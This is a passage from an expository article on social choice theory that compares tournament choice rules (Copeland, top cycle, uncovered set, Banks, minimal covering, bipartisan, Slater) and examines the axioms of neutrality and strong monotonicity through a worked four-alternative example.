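# Neutrality, monotonicity and independence under cycle reversal: axioms for choosing from a tournament

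## Tournaments and the rules that choose from them

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine many preferences into one decision, a tournament is a finite set of alternatives in which, for every pair, exactly one beats the other. The alternatives can be election candidates, football teams, draft laws or anything else that people compare two at a time. If one alternative beats all the others, hardly anyone disputes that it should win. But there may be no such alternative, because victories can form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Since the 1950s, economists, political scientists and mathematicians have proposed many rules for picking winners from a tournament, and on some tournaments these rules pick quite different winners.

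The simplest rule selects the alternatives with the most victories. It is named after Arthur Copeland, who argued for it in 1951, though Ramon Llull had described a version in 1299. It is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, strong monotonicity and independence under cycle reversal. Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives renames the winners in the same way. Under strong monotonicity, a winner that turns a defeat into a victory becomes the only winner. Independence under cycle reversal, the unusual condition, requires the winners to stay the same when every comparison along a directed cycle is reversed. The idea of characterizing Copeland's rule through reversed cycles goes back to a 1985 paper by Henriet.

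### Ballots, majorities and cycles

Suppose three voters rank four alternatives, best first:

- voter 1: b, c, d, a
- voter 2: a, b, c, d
- voter 3: d, a, b, c

Voters 2 and 3 rank a above b and voter 1 ranks b above a, so a beats b by two votes to one. By the same count, a beats c, b beats d, c beats d and d beats a, each by two to one, and b beats c unanimously. We call this tournament the four-alternative example. The ballots come from Peter Fishburn (1977), with the alternatives relettered. Moulin reprints them in *Choosing from a tournament* (1986), and Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein try out their rules on the same tournament in *Tournament Solutions*.

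| Alternative | Beats | Loses to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | d | 2 |
| b | c, d | a | 2 |
| c | d | a, b | 1 |
| d | a | b, c | 1 |

The score of an alternative is the number of alternatives that it beats. Many writers call it the Copeland score.

Each voter here has a consistent ranking, yet the majority prefers a to b, b to d, and d to a. Writing in 1785, the marquis de Condorcet wanted elections to go to the candidate who defeats each of the others, now called the Condorcet winner. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000) point out in *Choosing from a weighted tournament* that he knew a cycle can leave an election without one. The four-alternative example has none, since every alternative loses at least one match.

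McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that simple majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, so every tournament arises from some set of ballots. Brandt and colleagues present the proof as follows. For each pair in which x should beat y, add two voters. The first ranks x first and y second, followed by all the other alternatives in some order. The second ranks those other alternatives in the opposite order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, which gives x a two-vote lead over y, and their votes cancel out on every other pair because they disagree about it.

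The recipe uses two voters for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of alternatives, or m(m − 1) in total. That makes twelve for four alternatives, where three turned out to be enough. Adding one voter with any ballot makes the number odd and cannot overturn a lead of two. Later work by Stearns, and by Erdős and Moser, showed that the number needed is only of the order of m/log m. This still grows with m, so no fixed number of voters can produce every tournament.

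An election can lack a Condorcet winner, but this seems to be rare in practice. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, knows of only two such cases among more than 300 American single-winner elections with ranked ballots. Theorists had expected more. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, starts from a decade of formal results in which majority cycles were the norm and unbeaten alternatives were rare. If the American record is typical, the choice among tournament rules will seldom decide a large political election. But tournaments also arise outside politics. De Donder and colleagues mention comparisons of rapeseed yields and a consumer poll on nine brands of computer.

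A tournament records only who beat whom. If voters 1 and 2 each had a twin with the same ballot, b would beat d by four votes to one instead of two to one, but the tournament would be the same. Rules that also use the margin of each victory need more information than a tournament contains.

### Seven rules on one tournament

A choice rule assigns to every tournament a non-empty set of winners. The set can have more than one member because in some tournaments there are no grounds for picking a single alternative. In a three-way cycle, for example, each alternative has one victory and one defeat. A ranking rule assigns to every tournament an ordering of all the alternatives, with ties allowed.

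**Copeland's rule** selects the alternatives with the highest score, which in the four-alternative example gives {a, b}. Copeland winners are the closest to being Condorcet winners in the sense that they need the fewest match results reversed to beat every other alternative, an observation Holliday credits to Klamler. In the example, a needs only its loss to d reversed and b only its loss to a, while c and d have two losses each. The scores also give a ranking rule, which here ties a and b at the top and c and d below them.

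**The top cycle** lets far more alternatives win. It is the smallest non-empty set of alternatives whose members all beat everything outside the set. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) gives an equivalent definition, in which an alternative belongs to the top cycle if it can reach every other alternative along a chain of victories. In the example, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so all four alternatives win, including c, although all three voters prefer b to c. Moulin shows that if any number of alternatives are placed in a straight order and only the match between the first and the last is changed, so that the last one wins, the top cycle contains every alternative. Four alternatives, as in the example, is the smallest number for which this result looks unreasonable.

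**The uncovered set** excludes c. One alternative covers another if it beats both that alternative and everything that alternative beats, and the uncovered set consists of the alternatives that nothing covers. Here b covers c, because c beats only d, and b beats both c and d. Nothing covers a, b or d, so the uncovered set is {a, b, d}. An uncovered alternative reaches every other by a path of at most two steps. For example, d reaches b and c through a, whereas c needs three steps to reach b, through d and then a. Fishburn and Miller proposed the set independently. *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (Miller 2006) lists many competing definitions of covering, but the usual ones are equivalent in a tournament, where no pair can tie.

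The path definitions also allow short proofs of membership. To prove that a is in the uncovered set, it is enough to show that a beats b, a beats c and b beats d; the other three matches could have gone either way. Contet and colleagues prove that, with m alternatives, m − 1 match results always suffice to prove membership in the top cycle or the uncovered set. With eleven alternatives, proving that one is a Copeland winner can take up to fifty results, while the path-based rules need ten.

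**The Banks set** came out of Banks's question about which alternatives can win in a legislature under some agenda. Members vote on the alternatives two at a time in the agenda's order, and all of them look ahead to where each vote will lead. The possible winners are the alternatives at the top of a maximal chain, which is a set of alternatives that contains no cycle and to which no other alternative can be added without creating one. The four-alternative example has three such chains: {a, b, c} with a at the top, {b, c, d} with b at the top, and {a, d} with d at the top. No maximal chain has c at the top, because b beats both c and d and so can join the chain {c, d}. The Banks set is therefore again {a, b, d}.

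Dutta (1988), in *Covering sets and a new Condorcet choice correspondence*, introduced **the minimal covering set**. A set of alternatives is a covering set if, for each alternative x outside it, some member covers x in the set formed by adding x. Dutta showed that each tournament has a unique minimal covering set, and that it lies inside the uncovered set. In the example, {a, b, d} is a covering set because b covers c. It is minimal because no smaller set inside it qualifies. If any one of a, b and d is removed and then added back, it completes a three-way cycle, in which no alternative covers another. A single alternative also fails, because any alternative that beats it is uncovered when added.

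**The bipartisan set** is defined by turning the tournament into a game, an idea of Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton. Electowiki's *Bipartisan set* reproduces their abstract. Two players, such as political parties, each choose an alternative simultaneously, and the player whose alternative beats the other's wins. The game has exactly one mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with the same probabilities and neither could do better on average by choosing differently. The bipartisan set contains the alternatives that have a positive probability in that equilibrium. In the example, these are a, b and d, each with probability one third, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses c against this mixture loses to a and b and beats only d. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, choosing c averages −1/3 a round, so c has probability zero and the bipartisan set is {a, b,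 d}. The set does not always narrow the choice much. *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments* cites a result of Fisher and Reeves that the bipartisan set contains about half the alternatives in almost all large tournaments.

**Slater's rule**, from 1961, treats cycles more like errors in the record. It considers the orderings of all the alternatives that contradict the fewest match results, and selects the alternative at the top of each. The order a, b, c, d contradicts only one result, the victory of d over a. No other ordering does as well, because that match is the only one shared by the cycle through a, b and d and the cycle through a, c and d, so no other single reversal breaks both. The only winner is therefore a. Copeland's rule minimizes the reversals needed to produce a Condorcet winner, while Slater's minimizes the reversals needed to remove every cycle from the tournament.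 Copeland winners can be found by counting victories, but deciding whether an alternative is a Slater winner is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method stays fast on all tournaments as they grow.

### How far the rules can disagree

Four of the seven rules give {a, b, d} in the four-alternative example, so distinguishing them requires another example. Brandt and colleagues have a tournament equivalent to this one plus a fifth alternative, e, which beats b and loses to a, c and d. Because c beats e and b does not, b no longer covers c, and c returns to the uncovered set. It also returns to the Banks set, at the top of the chain {c, d, e}. The minimal covering set still excludes c. It can leave out e because a covers e, and without e, b covers c as before.

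| Rule | Four-alternative example | With e added |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | a, b | a |
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d, e |
| Uncovered set | a, b, d | a, b, c, d |
| Banks set | a, b, d | a, b, c, d |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| Bipartisan set | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| Slater | a | a |

In every tournament, the bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the top cycle. Copeland, Banks and Slater winners are also always uncovered. A Condorcet winner covers every other alternative, so if there is one, all seven rules select only it. The standard name for this property, used in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020), is Condorcet-consistency. Without a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set and the Banks set each have at least three members, whereas in the example Copeland's rule selects two winners and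 Slater's selects one.

Moulin argues that Copeland's rule can choose badly, using a tournament of four strong alternatives and nine weak ones. One of the strong alternatives beats all nine weak ones and loses to the other three strong ones. Its score of 9 is the highest, ahead of 8 for each of its strong rivals, so it is the only Copeland winner. Yet the uncovered set consists of exactly the four strong alternatives, so the winner loses to every other member of that set. This requires at least thirteen alternatives, because with twelve or fewer, at least one Copeland winner also belongs to the top cycle of the uncovered set. How much the example counts against the rule depends on whether a victory over a weak opponent should be worth as much as a victory over a strong one.

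People can also argue about axioms, which in this field are conditions on how a rule's choices from different tournaments must fit together. Four named alternatives play six matches, so there are 64 possible tournaments. For each tournament, a choice rule may pick any of 15 non-empty sets, which allows 15<sup>64</sup> rules, about 10<sup>75</sup>, most of them absurd. When a list of axioms excludes all but one rule, it describes what someone who adopts that rule is getting, although, as Holliday cautions, other lists single out other rules.

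Monotonicity requires a winner to remain a winner when it turns a defeat into a victory. The definition of a choice rule does not guarantee this, since it allows a rule that selects c alone in the four-alternative example but drops c once c's defeat against b becomes a victory. Monotonicity excludes such a rule, but it does not determine whether c should win in the original example.

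## Neutrality: names must not matter

Most of the roughly 10<sup>75</sup> choice rules for four named alternatives depend on the names. One selects a whenever a wins at least one match, and otherwise selects b. Neutrality excludes such rules by requiring that renaming the alternatives only renames the winners.

To state the condition formally, let σ be a permutation of the alternatives, which gives each of them one of the existing names and no two of them the same name. Applying σ to a tournament T produces a tournament σ(T), in which σ(x) beats σ(y) exactly when x beats y in T. A choice rule S is neutral if, for every T and every σ,

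S(σ(T)) = σ(S(T)).

The right-hand side is the set of old winners under their new names.

Suppose that σ renames a as d, b as a, c as b, and d as c. The four-alternative example then changes as follows.

| Original result | After renaming |
|---|---|
| a beats b | d beats a |
| a beats c | d beats b |
| b beats c | a beats b |
| b beats d | a beats c |
| c beats d | b beats c |
| d beats a | c beats d |

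Copeland's rule selects {a, b} from the original tournament. In the renamed tournament, d and a each have two wins, so the rule selects {d, a}, which is {a, b} under the new names. Slater's winner changes from a to d, and the uncovered set changes from {a, b, d} to {d, a, c}. All seven rules from the previous section are neutral because their definitions refer only to who beats whom.

Now suppose an official breaks ties between Copeland winners alphabetically. The winner is a in both tournaments, but the alternative called a in the second is the one called b in the first. Any fixed tie-breaking order has this effect. Sprumont notes in *Two stage Majoritarian Choice* that some of the simplest rules in the literature use an outside ordering of this sort. French electoral law breaks ties in favor of the older candidate, and Zwicker (2016) writes in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* that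 parties therefore favor older candidates in some elections.

Names can also matter when there is no tie to break. In *A Note on the Sum of Differences Choice Function*, Bouyssou gives a rule that numbers the alternatives, divides each one's victories minus defeats by its number, and chooses the highest score. Suppose a, b, c and d are numbered 1 to 4, d beats the other three, a beats b and c, and b beats c. Then d scores 3/4 and a scores 1, so a wins even though d is the Condorcet winner. This rule satisfies strong monotonicity and independence under cycle reversal, so those two axioms do not imply neutrality.

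### Alternatives and voters

The corresponding condition for voters is anonymity, which requires that the winners stay the same when any two voters exchange ballots. Zwicker defines neutrality similarly, requiring that when two alternatives trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result. Swaps are enough because a series of them can produce any renaming.

A voting rule can be neutral without being anonymous, or the reverse. If voter 1's favorite always wins, the rule is neutral but not anonymous. If a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes, the rule is anonymous but not neutral, since it favors the existing constitution. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, takes neutrality to mean that no alternative, such as the status quo, has a special role. A legislature may well want to give the status quo such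 a role, so neutrality is not always a reasonable requirement.

Rules that use only the tournament are anonymous by definition, as Brandt and colleagues point out, because renaming the voters does not change who beats whom.

Some papers use "anonymity" for what this report calls neutrality, the equal treatment of players. Feys (2026) does so in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, as did Ariel Rubinstein in his 1980 axioms for ranking the participants in a tournament. The usage is natural enough in sport, where the players are the alternatives and nobody votes.

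### Ties that symmetry forces

Take a three-way cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Rename x as y, y as z, and z as x. The results become "y beats z", "z beats x" and "x beats y", which is the same tournament, so a rule must select the same winners from it. But neutrality also requires the winners to be renamed in the same way, so if x wins, so does y; if y wins, so does z; and if z wins, so does x. Since a choice rule must select at least one alternative, all three win. A rule that always selects a single winner therefore cannot be neutral. Kruger and Airiau also note this conflict in *Refinements and Randomised Versions of Some Tournament Solutions*.

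The same argument works for larger tournaments. A renaming is a symmetry if it leaves every result unchanged. When a symmetry takes x to y, a neutral rule must select both or neither. If, for any two alternatives, some symmetry takes one to the other, every neutral rule selects all the alternatives. This happens, for instance, when five alternatives stand in a circle and each beats the next two.

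Feys shows that a more detailed record does not always break ties. If three football teams beat one another in a cycle, each by the same goal difference, and have identical results against every other team, no tie-breaker calculated from the match record can separate them. Football regulations then fall back on lots, coin flips or positions drawn before the tournament. Feys proves that if even one possible record has a symmetry that moves a player, no method that treats players alike can produce a complete ranking without ties from every record.

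The full ballots can sometimes determine a single winner when the tournament cannot. Feys cites a 1983 theorem of Moulin's about rules that use the full ballots, treat voters alike and alternatives alike, and always name one winner. Such a rule exists exactly when no whole number from 2 up to the number of alternatives divides the number of voters. With three alternatives, it exists for five voters but not for three. Three voters can cast the ballots x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, and replacing x with y, y with z and z with x only rearranges these ballots among the voters. If five voters cast them two, two and one times, the majorities still form a cycle, but the ballots no longer have this symmetry, a difference that a tournament rule cannot use.

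A neutral rule can select one alternative and reject another with the same score. In the four-alternative example, a and b have equal scores, and so do c and d. A symmetry preserves scores, so it must either swap a and b or leave both in place. Swapping them would turn "a beats b" into "b beats a", so they stay in place, and the same argument applies to c and d. The only symmetry is therefore the one that leaves every name alone, and a neutral rule may select any of the 15 non-empty sets. Slater's rule selects a and not b, and another neutral rule could select only c. Independence under cycle reversal is the axiom that requires equal treatment for equal scores.

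Once a neutral rule has chosen from the example, though, its choices from the 23 other tournaments that renaming can produce are settled too. This makes it possible to count the neutral rules for exactly four alternatives. The 64 tournaments fall into four types:

| Type | Tournaments | Sets a neutral rule may select |
|---|---|---|
| Straight order, no cycles | 24 | 15 |
| Four-alternative example, renamed | 24 | 15 |
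| One alternative beats a three-way cycle | 8 | 3 |
| A three-way cycle beats one alternative | 8 | 3 |

In the last two types, the members of the cycle win together or not at all, which leaves three possible winning sets. Multiplying the choices gives 15 × 15 × 3 × 3 = 2,025 neutral rules, down from about 10<sup>75</sup>. Sixteen of them select a single winner in every four-alternative tournament. But when all three members of a cycle beat the fourth alternative, these sixteen rules have to select the fourth, which lost all its matches.

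A neutral rule need not declare a tie even when all the alternatives have the same score. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) calls a rule irregular if it can leave some alternatives unchosen in such a tournament. No neutral rule can do this with three or five alternatives, because every tournament with equal scores then has symmetries that carry each alternative to every other. With seven alternatives, there are three types of tournament with equal scores, and one of them has only three symmetries, too few to carry each alternative to every other.

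### Brackets and agendas

A knockout competition with a bracket fixed in advance by name always produces one winner, so it cannot be neutral. Four players can be arranged in three different brackets, and in the four-alternative example these brackets produce two different winners.

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a–b and c–d | a–c | a |
| a–c and b–d | a–b | a |
| a–d and b–c | d–b | b |

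If the organizers use the first bracket for the renamed tournament from earlier, a beats b, c beats d, and a beats c in the final. Neutrality requires d to win, because d is the old winner's new name.

Organizers who know how each match would turn out may be able to choose the winner by choosing the bracket. Suksompong's *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice* surveys when this is possible. A player can win under some bracket if they beat at least half the field and, for every player they lose to, beat someone who beats that player. The survey also covers a model in which results are random and every player has some chance against every other. Even if that chance shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n as the number of players n grows, with high probability every player has a winning bracket. However, deciding whether a given player has one is NP-complete, so organizers may struggle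 to find it in a large competition.

In a legislature, the agenda plays the role of the bracket. Under the amendment procedure, common in English-speaking countries, members vote between the first two alternatives, then between the winner and the third, and so on. Suppose the three voters of the four-alternative example use the order b, a, d, c and each time vote for whichever alternative they like better. Then a beats b, d beats a, and c beats d, so c wins. Moulin shows that with this kind of voting every member of the top cycle wins under some order. The top cycle here contains all four alternatives, so whoever sets the agenda can make any of them win.

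Voters who look ahead are called sophisticated. In the second vote, between a and d, they know that d would lose to c in the final vote, so a vote for d is in effect a vote for c. Voter 3 likes d best and c least, and therefore votes for a. With voter 2's support, a survives and then beats c, so the same agenda now elects a.

### The sophisticated agenda algorithm

Moulin credits Shepsle and Weingast (1982) with a quick way to find the sophisticated outcome. It goes through the alternatives in reverse voting order. The first becomes the provisional winner. Each later alternative takes over only if it beats the current provisional winner and all previous ones. The last provisional winner is the outcome.

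For the agenda b, a, d, c, the algorithm therefore starts from c:

- c becomes the provisional winner.
- d loses to c, so c stays.
- a beats c, the only provisional winner so far, and takes over.
- b beats c but loses to a, so a stays and wins.

With a different order the result can be different. In this example it depends only on which alternative comes last on the agenda:

| Last on the agenda | Winner |
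|---|---|
| a | d |
| b | a |
| c | a |
| d | b |

Moulin observes that a rule that uses one fixed order is not neutral, because the order breaks the symmetry between the alternatives. He restores neutrality by running the algorithm for every possible order and collecting the winners. Renaming the alternatives changes which order produces which winner, but the collection covers all the orders, so the same winners appear under their new names. In the example, the collection is {a, b, d}, the Banks set.

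The two sets coincide in every tournament. In any order, each provisional winner beats all the earlier ones, so the provisional winners form a chain without cycles, with the final winner at the top. No alternative outside the chain beats all its members, since it would have taken over when its turn came. Any alternatives that can still be added to the chain therefore fit below the top, so the winner is at the top of a maximal chain and belongs to the Banks set. Conversely, the algorithm selects the top of any maximal chain if it processes the chain's members from the bottom up, followed by all the other alternatives. Each member takes over from the one below it, and nothing displaces the top one, because no alternative outside a maximal chain beats all its members.

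Collecting winners this way treats an alternative that wins under one order the same as one that wins under most. In the example, a wins under 12 of the 24 orders, and b and d under 6 each. Kruger and Airiau propose selecting only the alternatives that win under the most orders. This rule is also neutral, and in the example it selects only a. They tried it on six-alternative tournaments in which the top cycle contains every alternative. The Banks set always had at least three members, while their rule selected a single winner in all but three cases.

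They also point out that Copeland's rule arises from an even simpler procedure, in which the first two alternatives in the order play one match and the winner is chosen. With a fixed order this is absurd, since the other alternatives can never win. Over all orders, however, each alternative wins in proportion to its score. In the example, a and b win under 8 orders each and c and d under 4 each, so selecting the most frequent winners gives {a, b}, as Copeland's rule does.

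Any procedure that depends on an order of the alternatives becomes neutral if we choose every alternative that wins under at least one order. This does not make every such procedure sensible, because under some voting trees winning one more match can cause an alternative to lose the election.

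## Monotonicity and strong monotonicity

Suppose a choice rule S selects x from a tournament T in which y beats x. Let T′ be the same tournament except that x beats y. The rule is monotonic if x always remains a winner, and strongly monotonic if x always becomes the only winner:

- monotonicity: x ∈ S(T′)
- strong monotonicity: S(T′) = {x}

Both axioms compare tournaments that differ in the result of a single match. They also cover a winner that reverses several defeats, because they apply again after each reversal. Neither axiom restricts what happens when a loser wins an extra match.

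The two axioms are equivalent for a rule that always selects exactly one winner, since remaining a winner then means being the only one. They can differ when a rule allows ties.

### How winning a match can lose the election

Some voting trees fail even the weaker axiom. A voting tree is a bracket in which the same alternative may enter more than once. In Moulin's example, relettered here, a plays c, the winner plays b, the winner of that match plays d, and the winner of that one plays a. Suppose the results are those of the four-alternative example, except that c beats a. Then a wins the election, but if a beats c instead, d wins.

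| Round | If c beats a | If a beats c |
|---|---|---|
| a against c | c | a |
| Survivor against b | b | a |
| Survivor against d | b | d |
| Survivor against a | a | d |

When a loses to c, b then eliminates d, and a beats b in the last round. When a beats c, a also eliminates b, but then loses to d.

This can happen only because a enters twice. Moulin notes that the rule is monotonic if every alternative enters once, as in an ordinary knockout. The winner of a knockout has won every match it played, so it can be beaten only by alternatives it never met, and reversing such a result does not affect the bracket. Since a knockout selects one winner, it is also strongly monotonic.

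In a knockout where each of n alternatives enters once, however, some alternative can win by beating at most log<sub>2</sub> n others, which is three in a field of eight. Moulin therefore prefers trees with repeated entries, as long as they remain monotonic. The tree for the sophisticated agenda algorithm is one of these, and because it selects a single winner for a fixed order, it is also strongly monotonic. The Banks set, which collects the winners from all orders, is monotonic but not strongly monotonic.

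### The one-flip test

Changing one match in the four-alternative example shows how much the axioms differ. If d beats c instead of losing to it, then a beats b, b beats d, d beats a, and all three beat c. The top cycle shrinks from {a, b, c, d} to {a, b, d}, while the uncovered set and the Banks set are {a, b, d} before and after. All three rules selected d before the change and still select it, as monotonicity requires. None of them satisfies strong monotonicity, which requires them to select d alone.

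No neutral rule could do so, because a, b and d now form a cycle and must win or lose together. A rule that is both neutral and strongly monotonic therefore cannot select d from the original example.

The rule cannot select c either. If it did, strong monotonicity would require it to select c alone once c's defeat by b is reversed. But that reversal gives the same four-alternative example with b and c swapped, so by neutrality the rule must select b alone from the original example, which contradicts the assumption that it selects c. The remaining possibilities are {a}, {b} and {a, b}.

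Similar arguments settle the other types of four-alternative tournament. For example, suppose the rule selects the second alternative in a straight order, and we reverse its loss to the first. The second alternative is then at the top of a new straight order and must win alone. By neutrality, the rule selects only the top alternative from every straight order, so it cannot have selected the second one in the original order.

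Of the 2,025 neutral rules for exactly four alternatives, 63 are monotonic and three are strongly monotonic. Those three agree on every tournament except the four-alternative example and its renamings. In the example, Copeland's rule selects {a, b}, Slater's selects {a}, and the third selects {b}.

The 63 monotonic rules include the one that always selects everything and one that selects only the fourth alternative when a three-way cycle beats it. But monotonicity does exclude the sixteen neutral rules that always select a single winner. These rules must also select that fourth alternative. If it then beats a member of the cycle, it takes c's position in the four-alternative example, so c must win there. If c then beats b, it takes b's position, so b must also win in the example, which gives two winners.

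### Why Copeland's rule is strongly monotonic

Let x be a Copeland winner with score s, so that no alternative scores more than s. If we reverse x's defeat by y, the score of x rises to s + 1, the score of y falls by one, and no other score changes. Then x alone has the highest score, so Copeland's rule selects {x}.

The same argument applies to every rule S that selects only Copeland winners. If S selects x from T, then x is a Copeland winner in T, and reversing one of x's defeats makes x the only Copeland winner in the resulting tournament T′. Since S must select at least one alternative, S(T′) = {x}.

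It makes no difference how the rule chooses among the Copeland winners. It may choose alphabetically, which breaks neutrality, or neutrally, for example by adding up the scores of the alternatives that each winner beats and keeping the winners with the highest total. In the four-alternative example, a beats b and c, whose scores add up to 3, and b beats c and d, whose scores add up to 2, so this neutral rule selects a. Neutrality and strong monotonicity together therefore do not single out Copeland's rule.

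Without neutrality, a strongly monotonic rule need not be based on scores. A rule that selects a fixed alternative a from every tournament is strongly monotonic, and so is a knockout.

Moulin proves, however, that with eight or more alternatives, no voting tree always selects a Copeland winner. His proof uses a group of five alternatives and three outsiders, x, y and z. Every member of the group beats x and y and loses to z, while x beats y and z, and y beats z. If the five form a straight order, each beating all those below it, the top one has 4 + 2 = 6 victories and is the only Copeland winner. If each of the five beats two others in the group, they all have four victories, and z wins with five. Whether a voting tree selects a member of the group doesn't depend on the results within the group, which are all that differ between the two tournaments, so no voting tree can select the Copeland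 winner in both.

### When a loser wins a match

Suppose there are four alternatives a, b, c, d, and each beats all those after it, so Copeland's rule selects only a. If we reverse the match between a and d so that d wins, we get the four-alternative example, where the rule selects a and b. The change helps b, which did not play in the match, while d is still not selected. This does not violate strong monotonicity, because d was not selected before the change.

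*Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences* (Yang 2017) gives a similar example for a voting system that combines several tournaments. Each voter submits a whole tournament, a choice rule determines which alternatives that voter approves, and the alternatives with the most approvals win. Suppose the rule is Copeland's and there are three voters. Voter 1 has the straight order a, b, c, d, voter 2 prefers b to everything else, and voter 3 prefers d to everything else. Then a, b and d tie with one approval each. If voter 1 comes to prefer d to a, voter 1's tournament becomes the four-alternative example, so voter 1 now approves a and b. Then b wins with two approvals, and d is no longer a winner because a voter ranked it higher. So a rule can be strongly monotonic on each tournament and still produce a voting system that is not even monotonic.

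Repeated use of Copeland's rule can cause a similar problem. One way to rank alternatives is to put the Copeland winners first, remove them, put the Copeland winners among the rest second, and so on. Bouyssou (2002), in *Monotonicity of ‘ranking by choosing’*, gives a seven-alternative tournament where this method ranks d first and a above b. If the result between a and d is reversed so that a wins, b, c and d tie for the highest score. So b moves into first place, ahead of a, even though the only change was in a's favour.

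A ranking by score avoids this. It satisfies what Bouyssou calls strict monotonicity, which requires any alternative that wins an extra match to move strictly above everything it was previously level with. He considers this condition very strong, but useful for characterizing rankings based on scores.

### May's theorem

Strong monotonicity is the tournament counterpart of positive responsiveness, a condition that Kenneth May used in 1952 to characterize majority rule. His theorem concerns two alternatives, x and y. Each voter prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and the rule selects x, y or both. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if x wins or ties and one voter changes in x's favor, x wins alone.

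The proof, as Merlin presents it, begins with equal numbers of voters for x and y. Swapping the names of the alternatives produces the same ballots, cast by different voters, so anonymity and neutrality force a tie. If one indifferent voter then switches to x, positive responsiveness makes x the only winner, and x remains the only winner if it gains more votes. The same holds for y.

Positive responsiveness excludes many rules that are anonymous, neutral and monotonic. One such rule always declares a tie, and another declares a tie unless an alternative leads by more than two votes. Both fail positive responsiveness because a single vote does not always break a tie.

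With two alternatives, a tournament is a single match, and the corresponding result has a short proof. Suppose x beats y and a neutral, strongly monotonic rule selects y. Strong monotonicity implies that the rule would select y alone if y had won. By neutrality, it then selects x alone when x wins, which is a contradiction. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches a proof of the same form, which assumes that the less popular alternative wins and changes just enough votes to swap the two totals.

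Merlin describes May's theorem as a complement to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of harmless-looking conditions. May showed that with two alternatives, a different list leads to majority rule. Arrow thought it would not be easy to describe all the rules that satisfy May's conditions when there are more alternatives.

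### From matches to ballots

Raising a winner on one ballot does not always reverse a match. In the four-alternative example, a beats b by two votes to one. If we replace each voter with three who cast the same ballot, a beats b by six to three. If one of the six then ranks b above a, a still wins by five to four. The tournament does not change, so Copeland's rule still selects {a, b}, even though a voter has raised b, one of the winners. Copeland's rule is therefore not positively responsive as a rule for ballots.

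The same problem affects every neutral rule that uses only the tournament. If three alternatives form a cycle and each match is decided by a wide margin, neutrality forces a three-way tie, and one voter cannot break it. The problem can disappear in very small electorates. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) shows that with three voters, three alternatives and no indifference, even the top cycle is positively responsive. Whenever three such voters produce a cycle, raising any alternative on one ballot makes it the Condorcet winner.

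Other work uses these names differently. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, note that "monotonicity" refers to several conditions, and Merlin uses "monotone" for May's positive responsiveness. Shvydun (2015), in *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions*, uses "strict monotonicity" for a condition on losers that rise. "Strong monotonicity" is also a common name for Maskin monotonicity.

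| Condition on ballots | What changes | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Positive responsiveness | One voter raises a winner | It becomes the only winner |
| Maskin monotonicity | Voters reorder their ballots, but nobody moves anything above a given winner | It remains a winner |
| Shvydun's strict monotonicity | Voters raise a loser | The winners are the old ones, the former loser, or all of these |

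Copeland's rule fails all three, and a single example is enough to show the last two failures. In the four-alternative example, voter 3 has the ballot d, a, b, c. If this voter had started with a, d, b, c, then a would have beaten every other alternative and been the only winner. When voter 3 raises d above a, the winners become a and b. Strict monotonicity does not allow this, because b is neither an old winner nor the alternative that rose.

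When voter 3 changes back, b stops being a winner, even though the alternatives above and below b stay the same on every ballot. This violates Maskin monotonicity. Strong monotonicity on tournaments does not rule it out, because the reversed match, between a and d, does not involve b.

### Is the axiom too demanding?

Holliday and Pacuit call positive responsiveness "much too strong" for elections with more than two candidates. They cite a similar remark by Gerhard Woeginger, who found anonymity and neutrality natural and reported that critics usually object to positive responsiveness. In an election with a million voters, the condition would require one changed ballot to break any tie, even between candidates who beat one another in a cycle by wide margins.

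This objection is weaker for tournaments, since a winner has to reverse a whole match before strong monotonicity applies, and in a large electorate that usually takes many voters. But the extra victory may be over a very weak opponent. In the one-flip test, d gains its victory over c, which then loses to everything. Someone who accepted a, b and d as winners beforehand might ask why this should count against a and b, whose own results have not changed.

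One defense is that a tie is a kind of indecision. *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* gives this as the idea behind positive responsiveness: if a rule selects several alternatives, slight changes in preferences should be able to reduce them to one. This is convincing for Copeland winners, which have the same number of victories, the only thing the rule counts. It is less convincing for the uncovered set, which is more like a shortlist of alternatives that survive a particular objection. An extra victory for one of them does not revive the objection to the others.

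There are also conditions of intermediate strength. Yang considers one under which a winner that improves must remain a winner and no loser may become one. Horan and colleagues add that if a winner rises above y on a ballot, y must not be among the new winners. In the one-flip test, the top cycle does what both conditions would require, since d remains a winner, c drops out and no loser becomes a winner.

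The case for majority rule between two alternatives doesn't depend on positive responsiveness either. *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (2023) lists several replacements that other authors have proposed since 1983. Holliday and Pacuit use ordinary monotonicity and also require that x defeats y if all voters prefer x to y, and that adding two voters with opposite ballots never cancels a defeat. If x has a majority, removing all pairs of opposed voters leaves only supporters of x. Then x defeats y by unanimity, and it still does when the pairs are added back.

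### Extending May's conditions

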